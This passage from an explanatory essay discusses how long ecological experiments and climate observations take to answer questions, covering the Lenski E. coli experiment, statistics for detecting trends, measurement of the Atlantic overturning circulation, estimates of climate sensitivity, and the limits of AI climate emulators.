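Experimenters can also save time by choosing organisms with short generations. Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in February 1988, all from one ancestor. Every day, he or a colleague moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria doubled between six and seven times before the food ran out. By about 2003, the populations had reached 31,000 generations, which would take humans 775,000 years at 25 years per generation.

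Even with such a fast organism, the most striking result took 15 years. The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew much denser. The other 11 have not done so, although the experiment has passed 80,000 generations.

Lenski's team freezes samples every 500 generations, so Zachary Blount could restart evolution from different points in the experiment. In 2008 he, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that the ability to grow on citrate evolved again only in bacteria descended from samples frozen after about generation 20,000. Some earlier mutation had evidently made it easier. This serial dependence is in the biology itself, because more flasks would have improved the chance of each step, but the later mutation still had to follow the earlier one.

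In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues at another laboratory got *E. coli* to use citrate much sooner, within 12 to 100 generations, by putting it in conditions where it could hardly grow any other way. The long wait was therefore due to Lenski's method, not the trait. Blount and Lenski replied that they had wanted to know how chance and history shape evolution when nobody is selecting for a particular result, which the quicker experiment does not address.

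Organisms that reproduce quickly are well suited to testing general ideas about evolution. But a flask experiment has no winters, roots, grazing animals or centuries-old soil, so it cannot show what warming will do to a forest. Testing drugs for ageing on worms has a similar disadvantage.

### More data per year

Ecologists used to spend much of their time counting. Cameras, microphones and satellites now collect far more data than people could, and AI identifies the species. BirdNET, a program from Cornell University and Chemnitz University of Technology, recognises several thousand bird species by sound. With such tools, one person can monitor hundreds of places every day instead of visiting a few each spring.

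More accurate counts reduce measurement error but not the natural fluctuations of a population. Suppose a population naturally fluctuates by 20% from year to year and counting errors add another 20%. Together they make the counts vary by about 28%. Perfect sensors would reduce that to 20%. By the usual formula for detecting a trend, a 16-year study could then finish in about 13 years, and better sensors could not shorten it further.

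Records from a new technology also begin only when people start using it. Silva-Cala and colleagues point out that photographs from plant-identification apps cover only about the last decade, whereas the volunteers' flowering records go back to 1950. Ecologists who replace an old method with a new one have to use both for a while, or they may mistake the change of method for a change in nature.

AI may save more time by extracting data from records of past years. American Landsat satellites have photographed the land since 1972, and museums hold millions of dried plants labeled with dates and places. Software can read the labels, measure the plants and search the old images for changes that nobody was looking for at the time. Perret and colleagues similarly reconstructed more than a century of growth from wood they could collect in a few field seasons. This approach works only for things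 that left a trace, so no archive can show how a grassland would have responded to carbon dioxide levels it has never been exposed to.

### How much models can foresee

Knapp and colleagues make the main argument for long experiments. An ecosystem's first response depends on whatever limits it at the time, while its later response depends on slower parts such as soil and long-lived plants. The first few years of an experiment therefore may not show the size or direction of the eventual change.

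Other ecologists reply that researchers can measure many of these slow parts separately and put them into a *process model*, which calculates how plants, soil and water affect one another. This has worked in at least one important case. From the 1990s, modellers warned that extra carbon dioxide might speed up tree growth only temporarily, because bigger trees would lock up the nitrogen they needed to keep growing. In 2010 Richard Norby and colleagues reported that in an experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, extra carbon dioxide had increased a forest's growth by 24% in 2001–2003 but by only 9% in 2008, probably because the nitrogen supply was falling.

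At Cedar Creek, models that treated C4 grasses as unresponsive would have been wrong in the second decade because they left out an unexpected change in the soil. Yang and Anderegg also found that current global models reproduce how forests differ between places better than how they change over time, so a model's agreement with a map of today's forests is not enough reason to trust its forecast.

Modellers could measure this weakness without a new experiment by giving a model the first ten years of data from many long experiments, including some whose results did not change, and using it to predict the second ten. As with drug trials, the fairest test would use experiments still under way, so those experiments have to continue.

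Replication and models complement long experiments but do not replace them. Knapp and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of long experiments, want a network of them at many sites, designed jointly by ecologists and modellers. Several sites are needed to show whether a reversal seen at one of them is typical, but the experiments must also be long, because a three-year study cannot find a reversal that takes 12 years. Keeping old experiments going is therefore one of the few ways to save decades. If the carbon dioxide experiment at Cedar Creek, which began in 1998, closed this year, a replacement started in 2027 would not reach the same age until 2055.

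## How long climate observations take to settle a question, and what models add

Ecologists can try to get a quicker answer by setting up more plots, but climate scientists have only one Earth. They have to wait for a trend to grow larger than the climate's own fluctuations (internal variability) before they can be sure it is there. The deep ocean and the ice sheets also take centuries or longer to respond fully, so even a perfect measurement today captures only part of the change that today's carbon dioxide will cause.

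### How long a trend takes to stand out

Suppose that scientists fit a straight line to T yearly temperatures, and that each year lies above or below the line by a random amount of typical size σ. The standard error of the line's slope is σ divided by the square root of a sum, which adds up each year's squared distance from the middle of the record. For T years the sum is about T³/12, so:

Standard error of the trend ≈ σ√12 ÷ T^1.5

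Scientists commonly accept a trend of b degrees a year once it is twice its standard error. Solving for T gives:

Years needed ≈ (2√12 × σ ÷ b)^(2/3)

Global temperature fluctuates by about 0.1 °C from year to year and has risen by about 0.02 °C a year in recent decades. The expression in brackets is then 34.6, and the wait is about 11 years. Halving the noise would shorten the wait to about 7 years. After 11 years, a real trend of this size would pass the test only about half the time. Reaching 80% statistical power takes a record of about 13 years.

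Real records take longer to settle a question because warm years tend to follow warm years, so ten years of data hold less than ten years' worth of independent information. If φ is the correlation between one year's fluctuation and the next, the wait grows by a factor of roughly ((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))^(1/3). A correlation of 0.5 makes the wait 44% longer.

| Question | Years needed, independent noise | Years needed, correlation of 0.5 |
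|---|---|---|
| Is the world warming by 0.02 °C a year? | 11 | 15 |
| The same, with half the noise removed | 7 | 10 |
| Is a region with five times the noise warming at that rate? | 31 | 45 |
| Is the world warming by 0.03 °C a year or by 0.02 °C? | 17 | 24 |
| Is the world warming by 0.022 °C a year or by 0.02 °C? | 49 | 71 |

In 2011 Ben Santer and colleagues found that at least 17 years of data are needed to identify human influence on the temperature of the lower atmosphere.

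Changes in the rate of warming are harder to detect than the warming itself. In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues looked for a recent acceleration in global temperature and found none that they could distinguish from noise. They could have detected only an increase of at least 55% in the rate. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf then subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun. In the adjusted data, temperature rose significantly faster after 2015 than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945. If they subtracted the right amounts, they detected the acceleration years earlier than they could have from the raw record.

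Choosing what to measure can save even more time. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where natural fluctuations are small compared with this effect. In 2025 Santer and colleagues calculated that if scientists had started measuring with modern instruments in 1860, they could have detected the human influence there by about 1885.

### The slow response of oceans and ice

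If the amount of carbon dioxide in the air suddenly doubled, the land and the top of the ocean would do most of their warming within about a decade. The deep ocean would continue to take up heat for centuries. A simple model treats the ocean as two layers, and with typical values it gives:

Share of the final warming after t years ≈ 0.6(1 − e^(−t/4)) + 0.4(1 − e^(−t/250))

| Years after carbon dioxide doubles | Share of the final warming |
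|---|---|
| 10 | 57% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 500 | 95% |

An extra decade of observation adds little information about the slow part of the warming. If the final warming is 3 °C, temperature rises by only about 0.04 °C between the 50th year and the 60th, less than the usual difference between one year and the next.

Ice sheets change even more slowly. Sea level rose by 23 cm between 1901 and 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected a rise of 2 to 6 metres over 2,000 years if warming peaks at 2 °C, so nobody alive today will be able to check how accurate the projection was.

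### Measuring the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth, which helps keep northern Europe mild. Climate models predict that it will weaken as the world warms. A few studies warn that it could collapse, although Carbon Brief notes that the IPCC considers a collapse unlikely before 2100.

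Since April 2004 a line of instruments called RAPID has measured the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously at 26° north, between Florida and Africa. *Signal and Noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N* (McCarthy, Hug and colleagues, 2025) gives an average flow of 17 sverdrups, or 17 million cubic metres of water a second. But the flow over ten days has ranged from 32 sverdrups northwards to 4 southwards.

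Between 2004 and early 2023, the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) weakened by 1.0 sverdrup per decade, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.6. With another year of data, the National Oceanography Centre's *Latest RAPID data charts the weakening trend in the AMOC* (2025) gives a weakening of 0.9 sverdrups per decade, plus or minus 0.7. The Centre's *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* (2026) reports the same trend in the newest data, released in October 2026.

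These trends are statistically significant, but oceanographers want to keep waiting because the circulation may also have natural cycles that last for decades. A 20-year record could fall entirely on the downward half of one. McCarthy and colleagues treat the monthly values as independent, because a strong month has almost no bearing on the next, so their margin of error does not allow for such cycles. Under the same assumption, a version of the trend formula for monthly data gives a margin of about 0.6 sverdrups per decade, which matches theirs. The flow weakened sharply in the first eight years of the record, recovered until 2018 and then weakened again. After the recovery, the IPCC expressed less confidence in 2021 than in 2019 that the circulation had declined.

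Estimates of the necessary wait differ widely, partly because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Length of record needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues (2014), to detect a trend of the size that models predict | About 10 years | 2014 |
| Moat (2026), for a robust trend | About 30 years | 2034 |
| Lobelle and colleagues (2020), to detect a typical climate trend | About 40 years | 2044 |
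| McCarthy and colleagues, for a change twice the size of the noise | 38 to 48 years | 2042 to 2052 |
| Straneo (2026), for confidence in a long-term shift | About 50 years | 2056 |

Moat, who works with the RAPID team, reports in *Second Regional Scientific Forum* (2026) that the team wants measurements to continue until at least 2034 to tell natural variation from human influence. Fiamma Straneo, who helps lead a second set of instruments farther north, gave her estimate in the Salata Institute's *Will the AMOC slow?* (2026). The ten-year estimate proved too optimistic, since the trend was reversing as that decade ended.

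#### What better analysis saves

McCarthy and colleagues show that better analysis can save years of observation. Wind causes much of the month-to-month variation by pushing surface water around, but it has contributed little to the long-term trend. When they removed the wind's influence statistically, the noise fell by 30% and the signal by only 13%. At the current rate of weakening, the change would then reach twice the noise in 2042 instead of 2052.

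They also found that temperature and salinity at a single point, 3,000 metres down on the western side, contain about 60% of the slow signal. Measuring there is much cheaper than spanning an ocean with instruments, but it takes great precision. A warming of 0.03 °C or a salinity change of 0.004 units would alter the estimated flow by one sverdrup, and the instruments' target accuracy for salinity is 0.003. *Evaluation of a Reduced RAPID Array for Measuring the AMOC* is also about finding a cheaper set of instruments that would still be accurate. Neither approach reduces the number of years of observation needed, but lower costs make it more likely that someone will fund all of them. Measurements that are missed cannot be made later. In 2026 the US government tried to remove parts of a related observing system and relented only after pressure from the Senate.

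A collapse of the circulation would be detectable sooner than a slow decline. To collapse by mid-century, the circulation would have to weaken by about 5 sverdrups per decade, and a decline that fast would reach twice the noise in about ten years.

#### Whether older evidence can replace the wait

Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, agree that 20 years of direct measurements are too few to settle the question, but argue that older, indirect evidence already does. Ship measurements since the 19th century show that a patch of the North Atlantic south of Greenland has cooled while the rest of the ocean has warmed. In models, a weaker circulation causes such cooling. Salinity patterns, heat below the surface and silt grains on the sea floor also suggest a slowdown, and several of these records indicate that it has been about 2 sverdrups since the 1950s.

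In his reply to a referee, Rahmstorf used Bayes' theorem to show how weak pieces of evidence can add up. Suppose three independent records each give a 75% chance that the circulation has weakened, or odds of 3 to 1. If weakening and strengthening were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%.

The calculation assumes the three records are independent. If they all shared the same error, they would count as one record, and the probability would still be 75%. In the open review of *The AMOC is weakening*, the second referee calls the approach compelling but says many of the records are probably correlated. Both referees accuse Rahmstorf and Caesar of leaving out or dismissing studies that found no decline, and the second recommends rejection. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (2026), which the pair published in November, reaches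 the same conclusion but acknowledges some uncertainty about the size and timing of the slowdown.

The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) describes a consistent decline in deep flow at four sets of instruments along the western side of the Atlantic, partly offset by a strengthening in the east. In October, Rahmstorf (2026) highlighted an analysis of 17 *reanalyses*, which are reconstructions that combine a model with past measurements. The analysis found that the Atlantic overturning circulation had weakened by about 15% in three decades. In April, he and Caesar had judged the trends in reanalyses too uncertain to reconstruct the past circulation.

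Researchers have also used observations to choose between models, with conflicting results. Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* describes a 2025 study that puts the likely weakening of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) by 2100 at 18% to 43%. International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026) describes an April 2026 study that puts it at 42% to 58% with low to moderate emissions, compared with about 32% for the plain average of the models. The two teams compared the models with different features of the ocean, and further measurements can show which feature gave the more accurate projection.

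### Climate sensitivity since 1979

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Scientists have studied it intensively for decades, so its history is a good test of how far skill can replace observation. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The panel relied mainly on models from two groups, which gave roughly 2 and 4 °C, and widened that range by half a degree at each end.

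| Year | Assessment | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5 °C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6–4.1 °C |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4 °C |

Computers became vastly faster between 1979 and 2013, but the range stayed the same. Part of the difficulty was clouds, which can either reduce or increase warming and are too small for global models to simulate directly. Another part was that the warming so far is compatible with very different sensitivities:

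Sensitivity ≈ 3.9 × warming so far ÷ (extra heating − heat still going into the ocean)

Here 3.9 is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. By the IPCC's 2021 figures, the world had warmed by about 1.03 °C, the extra heating was about 2.2 watts and the ocean was taking up about 0.6. These figures give a sensitivity of 2.5 °C. But the extra heating could have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9 watts, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight air pollution has reflected. The sensitivity could therefore be as high as 4.5 °C or as low as 1.7 °C.

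The 2020 assessment, by Steven Sherwood and 24 other scientists, combined three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity: the temperature record since the 1800s, ancient climates, and studies of individual processes such as cloud formation. If one line rules out a value, the combined estimate can rule it out too, Inter Press Service explains. For example, pollution could have masked a high sensitivity in the temperature record, but if sensitivity were that high, the last ice age should have been colder than it was. The team put the chance of a sensitivity below 2 °C at under 5%, and above 4.5 °C at 6% to 18%, according to their account at Skeptical Science.

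Analysis saved time because nobody had to wait for the oceans to finish warming, but it used data that scientists did not have in 1979. By 2020 they had four more decades of observed warming, satellite measurements of clouds and radiation, ocean heat measurements from thousands of floats, and carbon dioxide measurements from air bubbles in ancient ice. A far more capable Charney panel could have combined its evidence better, but it could not have known how much carbon dioxide the air held in the last ice age until someone measured it in the ice. The real panel's central estimate of about 3 °C, based on good physics, has nevertheless held up for more than 40 years, and the later data mostly made people more certain of it.

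The range remains disputed at both ends. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis reworked the 2020 assessment with different statistical methods and newer data, and got a likely range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C. A 2025 report for the US Department of Energy also criticised the assessment for its subjective *priors*, according to *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025), a blog post that disputes the criticism. Priors are the probabilities that analysts assign before they consider the evidence, and the choice of priors would hardly matter if the evidence were overwhelming.

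Other recent work favours higher values. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared models with satellite measurements of the gap between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it emits. The gap has widened since 2001, and models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C reproduced this especially badly. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, argues for about 4.5 °C.

### Ancient climates as completed experiments

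Ancient climates show how much temperature changes once the oceans and ice have had thousands of years to respond, which no modern measurement can show. About 20,000 years ago, at the coldest point of the last ice age, the world was roughly 6 °C colder than before industrialisation. Less carbon dioxide, larger ice sheets and more dust together reduced heating by perhaps 7.5 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, so these figures give a sensitivity of 6 × 3.9 / 7.5, or 3.1 °C.

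The uncertainty comes from having to infer the temperature from shells and sediments. If the cooling was between 5 and 7 °C and the change in heating between 6 and 9 watts, the sensitivity could be from 2.2 to 4.6 °C. Better analysis of existing samples can narrow this range, as can new cores like SWAIS2C's from Antarctica. Both kinds of work can be sped up, because the slow climate change they study ended long ago.

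It is harder to tell whether the past resembles the future. Ancient sediments suggest that the Atlantic circulation weakened sharply several times as ice ages ended. Straneo points out that vast ice sheets were then releasing icebergs and fresh water into the North Atlantic, and that today's ice is unlikely to release as much. The ancient record shows that the circulation can change abruptly, but not how much warming would cause such a change now.

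### The eruption of Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. In January 1992, Hansen and colleagues published a forecast, made with a climate model, that the world would cool by about half a degree by late that year. The world cooled by about that much.

The eruption also let researchers test how water vapour amplifies temperature changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and in models this roughly doubles the warming from carbon dioxide. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues reported that the air had dried as it cooled after the eruption, much as their model predicted. When they switched off the water vapour effect, the model cooled less than the real atmosphere had.

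A forecast published in advance is strong evidence, and this one took less than two years to test. But the haze cleared too soon for the deep ocean to respond much, so the cooling does little to constrain the slow part of climate sensitivity. In 2005 Tom Wigley and colleagues used the eruption to estimate a sensitivity of about 3 °C, with a range of 1.8 to 5.2 °C, which is no narrower than Charney's. Climate scientists also cannot choose when the next large eruption will happen.

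### Many simulations of one Earth

Scientists can run the same century many times in a climate model, which is impossible in nature. In 2015 Jennifer Kay and colleagues described a set of simulations that began with air temperatures differing by less than a trillionth of a degree. All the simulations had the same greenhouse gases, but their weather soon diverged. The average of the runs shows the effect of the gases, and the differences between runs show internal variability.

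Averaging 40 model runs reduces noise of 0.1 °C to 0.016 °C, so a warming trend of 0.02 °C a year stands out after about three simulated years instead of 11. But this is the model's trend, and the real Earth has only one history. Such simulations are mainly useful for showing how much a single record can mislead. Clara Deser and colleagues found that 50-year trends in North American winter temperature differed greatly between runs, with some areas warming strongly in one run and cooling in another. A model is therefore not necessarily wrong if its average differs from what happened.

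### How old projections turned out

Climate models have existed long enough for scientists to check their early forecasts. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the others were wrong because of the emissions they assumed, rather than their physics. When the researchers accounted for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

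Those modellers had useful answers decades before anyone could confirm them. But in 1980 nobody could have known which models to trust, and a government that wanted confirmation would have had to wait until about 2000.

Models also have a much better record on global temperature than on other aspects of climate, so their success there is not a reason to trust them on every other question. Parts of the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have cooled in recent decades, while most models simulated warming there. McCarthy and colleagues point out that models reproduce the Atlantic circulation's past poorly, which weakens confidence in their predictions of it.

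### AI emulators

An *emulator* is a fast statistical or machine-learned model trained to reproduce a slower model or an observed record. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers described in 2024, combines equations for the motion of air with a neural network that learned the other processes from past weather. It can simulate about 70,000 days of weather in a day on one chip. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is entirely machine-learned and simulates roughly 1,500 years in a day. Both need sea surface temperatures as an input, so by themselves they cannot forecast how far the oceans will warm.

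Their developers and others have tested them outside the conditions they learned from, with mixed results:

- NeuralGCM responded plausibly when its developers made the oceans 1 or 2 °C warmer, but its climate drifted unrealistically at 4 °C.
- In 2025 Senne Van Loon and colleagues warmed one patch of ocean at a time in ACE2. The pattern of its response made physical sense, but it probably underestimated how much extra energy Earth radiates to space as it warms.
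- Samudra, an emulator of the ocean, runs about 150 times faster than the model it learned from. Its developers reported in 2025 that it had trouble staying stable while also warming by the right amount.
- Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong hurricanes from the training data of FourCastNet, a weather model, and found in 2025 that it could not forecast the strongest ones. It did better if it had seen such storms in another ocean.

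The hurricane result suggests why a much warmer world is difficult for an emulator, since there are no observations of such a world, from any ocean, to train it on. Developers can train on a physical model's simulation of that world instead. A version of ACE2 trained on simulations with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide reproduced the climate at three times the normal level well, but it also learned the physical model's errors.

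#### Fast computing and slow confirmation

An emulator can produce a century of forecasts within hours, but checking them still takes as many years of observations as before. If one emulator predicts warming of 0.02 °C a year and another predicts 0.022 °C, it will take about half a century of observations to tell which is right, and longer if the noise is correlated. As models improve, their forecasts will become more alike, so it will take longer to choose between them by observation.

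Observations narrow climate forecasts gradually. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) demonstrates this by using one run of a detailed climate model in place of the real world. After a simple emulator learned from that run's temperatures, the variance of its forecast for the 2040s fell by 42% to 54%, which would make the forecast range only about a quarter to a third narrower. The test kept the speed of the climate's response fixed, so it left out some of the uncertainty about the deep ocean.

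That uncertainty matters most if climate sensitivity is high. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) finds that low values would be easier to establish than high ones, because most of this century's warming comes from the fast response. The slow response, which strongly affects whether the final warming is 3 °C or 5 °C, will be largely unobserved in 2100.

Scientists choose many settings in physical models by trial and error, such as how quickly cloud droplets turn to rain. An emulator, as a fast copy of a model, could also let them try thousands of combinations and reject those that do not fit past observations. The best use of the extra speed may be to search for a quantity they can measure now on which the remaining models disagree, as Santer did with the stratosphere.

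### What would change people's minds

Scientists who trust climate models ahead of long observations do so because the models start from laws of motion and radiation that laboratories have tested thoroughly. This gives climate models an advantage over most models of the body. Rahmstorf expects the Atlantic circulation to weaken because models have long predicted it, and he considers agreement among several imperfect records enough confirmation. The second referee asked for an independent analysis that included every published record and allowed for the correlations between them, which would test his case fairly without new years of data.

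Straneo also expects a slowdown, but she wants several more decades of direct measurements, from the same instruments in the same places, before she calls it established. She does not accept the temperature patterns, which have to be interpreted with models, or the ancient record as a substitute.

Other critics think that models exaggerate warming. In 2018 Ross McKitrick and John Christy, who helped to write the Department of Energy's report, proposed testing models against temperatures about 10 km above the tropics, where nearly all models predict strong warming. Between 1958 and 2017, the models simulated warming there of 0.33 °C per decade on average, while weather balloons recorded 0.17 °C. Other scientists reply that natural variability in the Pacific explains part of the difference. A longer record will help to separate natural variability from model error, because only a natural swing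 should eventually reverse.

Hansen treats the next few years as a test of his view that climate sensitivity is high. He expects 2027 to be about 1.7 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, while a statistical model by Hausfather gives about 1.61 °C. The gap is no larger than normal year-to-year variation, so the temperature in 2027 alone cannot show who is right. If the two forecasts implied warming rates of 0.03 and 0.02 °C a year, choosing between them would take about 17 to 24 years of temperature data, or less if scientists can remove the effects of El Niño.
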